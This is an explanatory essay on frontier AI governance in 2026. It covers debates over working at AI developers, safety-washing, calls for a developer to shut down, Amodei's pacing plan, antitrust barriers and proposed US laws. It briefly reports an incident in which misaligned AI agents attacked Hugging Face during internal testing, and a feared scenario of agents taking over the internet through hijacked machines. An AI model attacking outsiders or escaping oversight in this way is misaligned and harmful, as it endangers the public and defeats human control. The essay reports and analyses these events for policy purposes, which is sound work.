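Joe Rogero works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. When software engineers ask him whether they should work at a frontier developer, he always says no. He thinks these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them is on course to control such machines. He cares much less about whose safety plan is best than about whether a company could notice that its efforts were failing and stop until it understood more. He thinks every major developer fails that test.

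The AI Safety Index's low grades for existential safety suggest that the danger may be nearly the same whichever developer leads. If so, those who refuse to engage lose little by ceding the frontier and gain whatever delay their refusal brings. This argument is less convincing for harms on which developers clearly differ. Rogero also accepts some contact with developers. He suggests that engineers consider METR and Redwood Research, whose staff have investigated OpenAI from the inside.

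Excluding only the worst developers requires less pessimism than excluding all of them. A customer can refuse to buy from xAI while believing that someone will build powerful AI and that some developers will handle it tolerably. Most alternatives to a low-ranked developer are better, so there is less reason to fear a worse replacement. Refusing the worst also sets a minimum standard for everyone else. But it doesn't apply to the leading developers, and the July 2026 hacking incidents happened at the two companies with the best grades.

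Supporting one careful developer makes most sense to someone who thinks safety research is badly underfunded. In a thread started by Mikhail Samin on the forum LessWrong, one reader puts the world's spending at $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. On those figures, a company that added $0.1 billion to each would double safety spending and raise capabilities spending by 0.05%. Even a company that spent a thousand times as much on capabilities as on safety would increase safety spending by a larger percentage than capabilities spending. The calculation assumes that rivals don't spend more in response and that the extra safety money goes to the problems that matter.

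### Whether a careful competitor speeds everyone up

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported new researchers through the AI Safety Camp programme, argues that rivals do respond. In a 2025 history of Anthropic's founders, he describes their time at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei co-led the team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once, when leading university labs considered ten chips a luxury. He meant to build the model fast and then hold it back, but OpenAI soon put it on sale.

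Several of the future founders also published a paper in 2020 on how a model's performance improves with its size, training data and computing power. Ellen thinks this pointed competitors towards the same method. Citing the journalist Karen Hao's reporting, he says researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta asked for more resources after seeing GPT-3. Most of their leaders held back until ChatGPT appeared. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

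He thinks Anthropic then repeated the pattern. In 2023 it told investors that it would build a model ten times more capable than the strongest one at the time, and it later released features that ChatGPT lacked. Ellen concedes that none of these was a major advance, that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI, and that his history is not a balanced analysis.

Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives the best reply. He argues that if developers had gone slower in the early years, chips would still have improved, and someone could later have scaled up much more suddenly. He guesses that avoiding this did more good than all the extra safety work a slower pace would have allowed. Ellen answers that the stock of chips isn't fixed, because chipmakers produce more when AI companies buy more.

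Ellen's history is good evidence against the claim that rapid scaling was inevitable in 2019. It is weaker evidence about 2026, when several well-funded companies are scaling and would continue if one stopped. It is also more relevant to founding or funding a new developer than to buying from an existing one.

### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means using safety work to make a company look safer than it is. Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) lists it as one of four reasons for safety researchers to stay away from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. People who believe that careful experts are in charge may also see less need for restrictions.

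Ellen's other reasons concern the work itself:

- Safety researchers can't keep up with colleagues who are making models more complex and connecting them to more of the world.
- Methods for inspecting and steering models help to turn them into products, and research on dangerous abilities can inspire others to build them.
- Competition changes what a company wants, and it can move researchers to work they never agreed to do.

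Rogero makes a similar case about reinforcement learning from human feedback and adds that even tests for dangerous abilities can become targets for engineers who want a more capable model.

Safety-washing and Amodei's race to the top both depend on responsible practices attracting recruits. Ellen complains that some of those recruits make the models more powerful. He and Amodei can both be right. The net effect depends on whether the practices that spread reduce danger more than the recruits increase it.

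The claim that safety-washing also weakens support for regulation is harder to establish. Ellen's best example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against critical harms. Anthropic asked legislators to remove penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. It supported the bill only weakly after amendments, and the governor then vetoed it. This shows that a company with a reputation for safety lobbied to soften a safety law, but not that its reputation persuaded anyone.

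Anthropic's safety staff have also made the company look less safe. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A company that employed safety researchers only to look safe would hardly want them to write that.

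One reader told Ellen that if a worried researcher turns down a job, the company will hire someone less skilled and less concerned about safety. The reader argued that safety-washing would continue, only slightly less effectively, and that the company's shared beliefs would shift because fewer people inside it would be arguing for caution. A staff member of 80,000 Hours, which recommends some of these jobs, also disagreed with Ellen.

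Ellen thinks these replies address jobs one at a time. He wants 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to jointly stop recommending such jobs and to say publicly that the companies have not kept their side of the bargain. He would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking people" take the jobs. That makes sense if the main harm is that good researchers make the companies look respectable. It would be a bad trade if those researchers' technical work matters, because the companies would have weaker safety teams as well as worse reputations.

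### The excuse available to everyone

According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but believe they have to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Ellen points out that staff at all the leading companies can reason this way about one another. If each developer continues because it fears the others, none will stop, even if all would prefer to. And since only one developer can be the most careful, most of those that justify continuing by claiming to be the most careful must be wrong.

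The argument could still be true for the one developer that really is the most careful, and outsiders can check a claim to be the most careful against the developers' records. But that developer also has to be better than its likely replacement by enough to outweigh the harm of speeding up the race, and whether it is depends on who would gain if it left.

Fear can also lead a developer to exaggerate how bad its rivals are, which can then justify almost any risk it takes itself. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China among people who wanted to justify pushing ahead.

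Some refusers hold that nobody may build something with a serious chance of killing everyone, even if a worse person would otherwise build it. Supporters of Anthropic reply that its presence makes everyone's death less likely, so the rule would forbid something that protects people. Better evidence about rivals won't settle this disagreement, because it is partly moral. But people who believe that Anthropic increases the total danger have a reason to refuse it even without the moral rule.

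### Safety measures that only careful developers adopt

Refusers can extend their case to safety research done outside the companies. Suppose an independent group shows that a new model needs another month of tests before release. If no law requires the tests, a cautious developer runs them and loses a month. A reckless one skips them, gets ahead, attracts investment and uses its stronger models to speed up its own research. People who argue this way usually want more effort to go into policy, so that every developer has to run the tests.

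So far, developers don't seem to have lost the lead by taking care. The three companies with the best safety grades also have the strongest public models. This may be because much safety research makes models easier to direct and therefore easier to sell, as Ellen and Rogero complain. Such research doesn't slow developers down, and reckless ones have a commercial reason to adopt it too. The argument that taking care slows developers down applies better to measures that only add time or expense, such as longer tests or refusing to answer risky questions about biology.

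Public pressure also falls mainly on careful developers. In 2022, Scott Alexander warned on his blog Astral Codex Ten that a campaign to shame AI companies would most harm those most capable of feeling shame, naming DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, he argued, companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would take the lead. He asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to reach it in 2044. He made up the dates and conceded that a thirty-year gap might allow enough progress on alignment to change the answer.

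Alexander's objection is serious against refusing every developer, but weaker against excluding only the worst, because the careful companies would then gain. However, a developer that feels no shame will change only if it loses something it needs.

### Keeping a norm against building it

Refusal may still affect what the public considers acceptable, even if it does the developers no harm. Alexander imagined oil companies and environmental activists belonging to a single "fossil fuel community" and going to the same parties, and said AI safety worked this way. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, makes the same comparison in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She finds it easier to explain a protest to the public when activists and companies are clearly on different sides.

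Her colleague Felix de Simone came to PauseAI from environmental policy. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he says climate campaigners learned not to trust industry after companies such as Exxon lied about the effects of fossil fuels. He objects to sorting AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all are in the same race. In his view, every friendly partnership makes it a little harder to tell the public that the whole project is unacceptable.

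The comparison with Exxon fits the companies' incentives better than it fits their public statements. Exxon hid what it knew, whereas senior people at Anthropic say openly that their technology could kill everyone. Alexander also thought hostility would have drawbacks. AI companies give safety researchers money and access to the latest models, and most AI researchers like their field. If safety advocates attacked the field, researchers might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

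Insiders' achievements have been fragile, however. Transformer credits them with a 2023 US executive order on AI, the UK AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Advocates who rely on access to officials have little protection when the officials change, so they have some reason to seek public support as well. Winning that support would require them to shun the companies only if the public can't be persuaded while safety advocates work there.

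### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had a financial interest in the industry because he owned shares in OpenAI.

He did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing and had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the race to make companies cut corners or skip oversight steps. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he never called the safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and he did not think private companies should decide alone whether to build such systems. His reasons for leaving Anthropic would therefore apply to any frontier developer,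 even a sincere one.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also backed much of what Coxon said, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). Marks wrote that developers keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon and the colleagues who stayed seem to disagree mainly about whether that fear justifies taking part.

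Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had resigned with similar warnings and attracted much less notice. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile republished by Hindustan Times, reports that the leaders of rival developers agreed within days that it was time to slow down. Trump replied that the only guardrail the country needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China accused American executives of fearmongering.

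Coxon probably didn't cause the leaders' change of tone by himself. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had criticised racing two days before Coxon resigned (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The Hugging Face attack had also given the public a concrete example of what might go wrong. Coxon's resignation seems to have spread a concern that was already growing within the industry.

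Forlini (2026) complains in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon gave no evidence of negligence, named no project to close and proposed no law. The point about evidence is fair, because outsiders can't check a general warning. But Coxon did say what he wanted. In the translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he is hopeful about agreements between American developers to limit their pace, and says that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Coxon is sincere but that human extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and would rather debate disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

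Rogero doubts that anyone should join a developer in order to sound the alarm later, because companies keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious. Coxon held no senior post and didn't need secret information, yet his warning spread further than most. But people listened largely because he had worked at both companies, so his success is a poor argument for never joining one.

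### The proposal that a company should shut down

Dickens (2026) argues in *A frontier AI company should shut down* that a frontier developer, no matter which one, should do as a company what Coxon did. It should close and announce that nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe and that it refuses to build the thing that kills everyone. Dickens thinks there is minimal chance of this happening, but that it is still worth saying what a company ought to do.

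Dickens expects two gains from a developer shutting down. Governments would have to take the danger seriously if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gave up its business over it. Rivals that say they would slow down if others did would also see one developer actually stop. He doubts that a shutdown would be enough to produce regulation or a coordinated slowdown, but he still prefers it to racing ahead while doing some safety research, which he thinks is even less likely to work.

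The most obvious loss is the company's safety research. Dickens thinks such research does little to reduce the risk of AI taking over, and that much of it doesn't need the newest models, so researchers could study existing ones or arrange access to another company's. He also suggests that the company could instead spend all its money on safety research and coordination.

A company that shut down would also lose its place in policy talks, since governments consult developers partly because they build the models. Ellen would not miss Anthropic's lobbying. Anthropic's former leaders might even be taken more seriously for a while, because nobody could accuse them of protecting their profits, but they would know less each month about what the frontier systems could do.

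Whether the trade is worth making depends first on how hard it is to make AI safe. In 2025 Redwood Research published Joshua Clymer's plan for Magma, an imagined responsible developer. The plan lists "self-destruction" as one way Magma's work might end. Clymer reasons that shutting down at once is most promising if safety is very difficult, so a developer that is unsure of the difficulty has less reason to shut down. Dickens thinks safety probably is very difficult. If he is right, the lost research would have achieved little, and the warning is worth more.

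The effect of a shutdown also depends on who would get what the company left behind. Commenters on *A frontier AI company should shut down* expect customers to move to a competitor that may be less safe. Some think the US government would demand the models, chips and research on national security grounds. One imagines an unscrupulous rival boasting to investors that AI had become so powerful that a competitor closed out of fear. Another replies that most of the benefit would come from the company's researchers, if they refused to make models more capable anywhere else.

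One commenter cites OpenAI as proof that a shutdown would fail. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reversed the decision when Microsoft offered to hire the staff. This is an imperfect test, because the board had removed a chief executive rather than closed the company. But it shows that directors can't stop employees from continuing their work if they want to and have somewhere else to do it. A shutdown that most of the researchers supported would have a much better chance.

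People might not believe a developer's stated reason for closing. If a struggling developer closed, most would assume that it had run out of money. A closure by Anthropic or OpenAI would be harder to dismiss, but those are the companies whose safety research and influence supporters of engagement most want to keep. In June, some readers worried that Anthropic's conflict with the White House would make a shutdown look like surrender. Others thought a shutdown would have much effect only if the public had already seen signs of danger. The Hugging Face attack a month later was such a sign. The response to Coxon suggests that a gesture that requires sacrifice can now get attention, but governments' first reactions to him give less reason to expect regulation.

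Commenters also suggested less drastic versions. A company could stop training larger models but keep selling and improving the ones it has, or announce that Mythos 5 would be its last advance. It would keep its income and many of its researchers, at least until rivals' models made its own obsolete. The signal would be weaker, since outsiders might see the decision as ordinary business strategy. But the company could reverse the decision more easily if no other company followed.

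Dickens asks people who think a careful company should shut down eventually, but not yet, to say what conditions would require it to shut down and how anyone will know when those conditions have been met. His question is pressing for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both preparing to sell shares to the public. One contributor to the discussion suggests that any company planning such a sale should first write into its governance the power to close if its work looks too dangerous. After the sale, it would have to ask its new shareholders for that power.

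## The case for rules that bind every developer

A developer achieves little by shutting down in protest unless governments or rivals respond, or by leading by example unless rivals copy it. People who want common rules don't want to depend on either response. If every frontier developer has to run the same tests and observe the same waiting periods, a careful one doesn't fall behind by doing so. A ministry or an investor also has less reason to fear handing the lead to a worse developer, because whoever leads must meet the same standard.

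Binding every developer works only if the rules reach developers that don't want them, outsiders can tell who is complying, and developers that refuse face consequences. Developers and legislators proposed several schemes in 2026, and most fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

In June 2026 Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The same month Amodei called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic also wanted the option of a coordinated pause.

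In July, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to do it together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this let people sign without believing that a slowdown was already necessary or holding any particular view of the risks.

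By one count on 28 July, 546 signatories worked at Anthropic (about 10 percent of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 at Google (about 2 percent). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, though OpenAI expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing, so the letter is little evidence of whether xAI, the American developer with the worst safety grade, would accept common limits.

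Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the letter decent by the standards of 2024, but thought it played down the danger. He doubts that security measures or oversight would do much good once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for progress to slow immediately. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. He had seen little point in the pause others proposed in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. He now thinks an extra year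 or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, though he doesn't want them to stop training models altogether.

### The three steps of the September plan

Amodei's plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order.

| Step | Whom it binds | What others would check | If a developer declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, by its own promise, and any developer that volunteers or whose government requires it | Whether staff follow the company's stated safety practices, what incidents occur, and how well aligned its models and training processes are | Nothing happens unless a law requires evaluators |
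| Coordination among companies in democracies | Developers that join, or all of them if a law sets the limits | Common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, largely through the embedded evaluators | It can ignore a voluntary agreement, but not a law |
| Global coordination | Governments that sign, possibly including China's | Compliance with each agreement, which Amodei expects to be hard to verify | Chinese developers face chip controls whether or not their government signs |

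Embedded evaluators make the rest of the plan checkable. Anthropic would give them desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as its own risk assessors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, which matters because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. Six METR researchers have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

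Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to coordinate companies in democracies because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*). Since laws take time, he wants companies to agree on standards in the meantime. A company could abandon these standards without penalty and might gain ground on those that kept to them.

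Amodei divides coordination with China into four levels. The two governments could start by banning AI assistance for biological weapons, and then require developers to test powerful models before release. A more ambitious agreement would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks the last level, a full pause, is unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

He compares the speed limit to SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, the policy specialist Aditya Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering users' questions. He points out that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which countries could not detect from a distance.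 By the same logic, early agreements with China are more likely to cover the models that developers release than their internal research.

### How rival developers replied

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei the same day and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace.

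Musk qualified his statement that "Dario is right" by adding that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He also had a commercial reason to be friendly, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres, as IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports.

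Sinha complains that none of these endorsements named a rate of progress, so the endorsers gave up nothing by making them. The complaint is fair to Musk but a little unfair to OpenAI, which had stopped some training. A limit that applied only to releases would not have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

### What the law would require

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a US law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

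- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or a third party it approves, would test models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, officials could block its release, and even its training or internal use, through a defined procedure.
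- **Embedded evaluators.** Every covered developer would have to admit them.
- **A waiting period.** A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
- **Standards that rise with capability.** Officials could stop training or deployment if a model reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

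Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. A company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

Anthropic has begun to do some of this alone. It postponed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January 2027, and plans to wait longer if its security and safety measures still fall short. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making the next generation more capable. During the wait, staff can use the model for safety and security research if they have found it safe for internal use. A common rule can set a longer wait than a developer would accept alone. Anthropic is prepared to wait 14 days on its own, but it wants every developer to wait 60 to 90.

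OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework in June. It would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that works with developers on testing, and make it the government's main body for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also proposed evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, and a national strategy for resilience in computing, biodefence and cybersecurity. A critique in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the obligations listed in the blueprint are really a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". For example, nobody can compare developers' reports until someone settles how they should all measure the same risks.

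The power to block a model matters even more. If CAISI can evaluate a model but not block it, the developer still decides whether to release it, and a developer in a close race has strong reasons to go ahead. Amodei's principles would give that decision to officials in the worst cases. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes his proposal as more detailed, with more explicit limits, than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

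Anthropic's lobbying has been less clear-cut. Before the November essay, a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin complained that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei's essay comes closer to what these critics want, but it is only an outline, so the bills Anthropic supports will be better evidence of its position.

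### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Until a law requires it, developers that want to slow down together have to agree among themselves. In the United States that may be illegal, whatever their motives. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks a court could easily see a joint pause as a restriction of output, one of the classic offences under the act.

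A company that slows down by itself does not violate Section 1, because Section 1 covers only agreements. Felstead uses OpenAI's charter to show how hard it can be to tell a company's own decision from an agreement. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project might count as its own decision. But OpenAI also promises to assist that project on terms set case by case, and the other developer would presumably have to consent, which could make the promise an illegal agreement.

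Uncertainty alone can deter companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. He describes several possible safe harbours:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts apply the rule of reason to joint research and award only actual damages instead of triple. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review.
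- Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies that share information about cyber threats.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could bring back the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add explicit protection for AI safety research.
- Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they carry it out.

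Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. But Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have also approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

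Even OpenAI doubts that developers need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with each other, and it had already been holding such discussions with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

This disagreement is partly about what the companies want to do together. They can probably share warnings and test methods under existing law. Agreeing on how fast to advance or when to release a model is riskier. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies' 2014 statement allowing companies to share cyber threat information doesn't necessarily cover such agreements. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concrete concern. A law that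 set the pace would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because developers would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

### A cartel of incumbents

Ferguson suspects that leading companies want rules to keep others out. The American Conservative argues that Anthropic could afford regulations that would strangle a new company, and that limits might also hurt open-source models, which may be Anthropic's greatest long-term competition. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a small group of companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. Sinha adds that requiring a separate certificate for each level of capability could lock in the companies' ranking at the time the law took effect.

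Legislators can answer much of this by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier safety, covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The June draft that preceded it put the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company about to cross a threshold would still face new costs just as it became a serious competitor. But Amodei's waiting period should slow the leaders most, because it applies to models that are a large advance on earlier ones.

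Sinha also argues that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March weakens the theory that the company has captured its regulators. The industry is also divided. By his account, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company called Trump in August and blocked a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the top three developers.

The cartel objection is strongest against a private agreement under an antitrust exemption, because smaller competitors may never learn what the leading companies agreed among themselves. With legislation, they can lobby against the bill and read its final text.

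### Who the referees work for

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic. He expects Amodei to revise any that hinder the company. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators at Anthropic would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

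Pay is part of his argument. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he says evaluators with the same skills who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply to work there. If Anthropic's own funders instead pay them a salary close to Anthropic's, he says, they won't be independent.

Critics also question METR's existing ties. METR takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative points out that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, which Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky co-founded. The magazine also says Anthropic will pay Accenture, its other evaluator, $1 billion over five years.

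METR's record is somewhat reassuring, since METR publicly called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate. Accenture has no comparable record, and a payment of that size gives it a much more direct reason to be lenient. Even a fully independent evaluator can't do much if the developer can withdraw its access. Amodei's call for official testing, with power to block a model, addresses Karpf's complaint about self-regulation better than the September plan did. If officials approve private testers for this work, they will still need rules on who pays the testers and when the testers can take jobs with developers.

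The investor David Sacks thinks that the leading companies don't need anyone's permission to slow down, and that liability for damage already gives them a reason to avoid misaligned models. Sinha answers that the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked outsiders, so OpenAI's customers had little reason to punish the company. Liability also comes after the harm, and he doubts anyone could insure against a catastrophe. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

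### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an independent evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They will also meet regularly to develop standards.

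All five leading American developers, including xAI, signed the accord, so it covers the companies that an American law would most need to reach. But it has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

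China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation is wrong about the final step of Amodei's plan, since he wants agreements with China and welcomed the hotline the White House set up with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. But he also wants the United States to widen its lead over the next three to five years, through chip controls and stronger protection against copying, to leave more room to negotiate limits later. Chinese leaders can reasonably see this as a plan to make them negotiate from weakness. They would also gain little by signing an agreement if the chip controls stayed in place.

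### What had begun by December 2026

By early December Congress had passed no law to pace frontier development. California, New York and Illinois had frontier safety laws, and the European Union had its own powers over developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, hoped to bring a combined AI package to the House floor in December. House Republicans wanted to pass their summer AI bill before Democrats took control on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

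Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require developers to manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. The June draft provided for audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The lawmakers' summary of the bill, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), does not list Amodei's waiting period as a requirement. The bill as introduced would also have stopped states from adding their own duties in these areas. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would leave stronger state laws in force, but nobody had released its full text by the end of the month.

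The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

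Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. Common rules that are too weak would leave every developer equally free to build something dangerous, which also worries Soares. The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump can still veto whatever they pass, and they would need Republican votes to override him.

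### Developers outside the rules

Even a strong American law would not bind a developer in China that trains its models there and publishes their weights. Governments and companies elsewhere would still have to decide whether to deal with it. Amodei combines exclusion with limited engagement. He supports three bills to tighten chip controls, according to Mowshowitz, while seeking agreements with Beijing on biological weapons and testing. These policies may conflict. Sinha cites a formal model in which the trailing country stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. He also warns that anything that slows China will slow other countries trying to catch up, including India.

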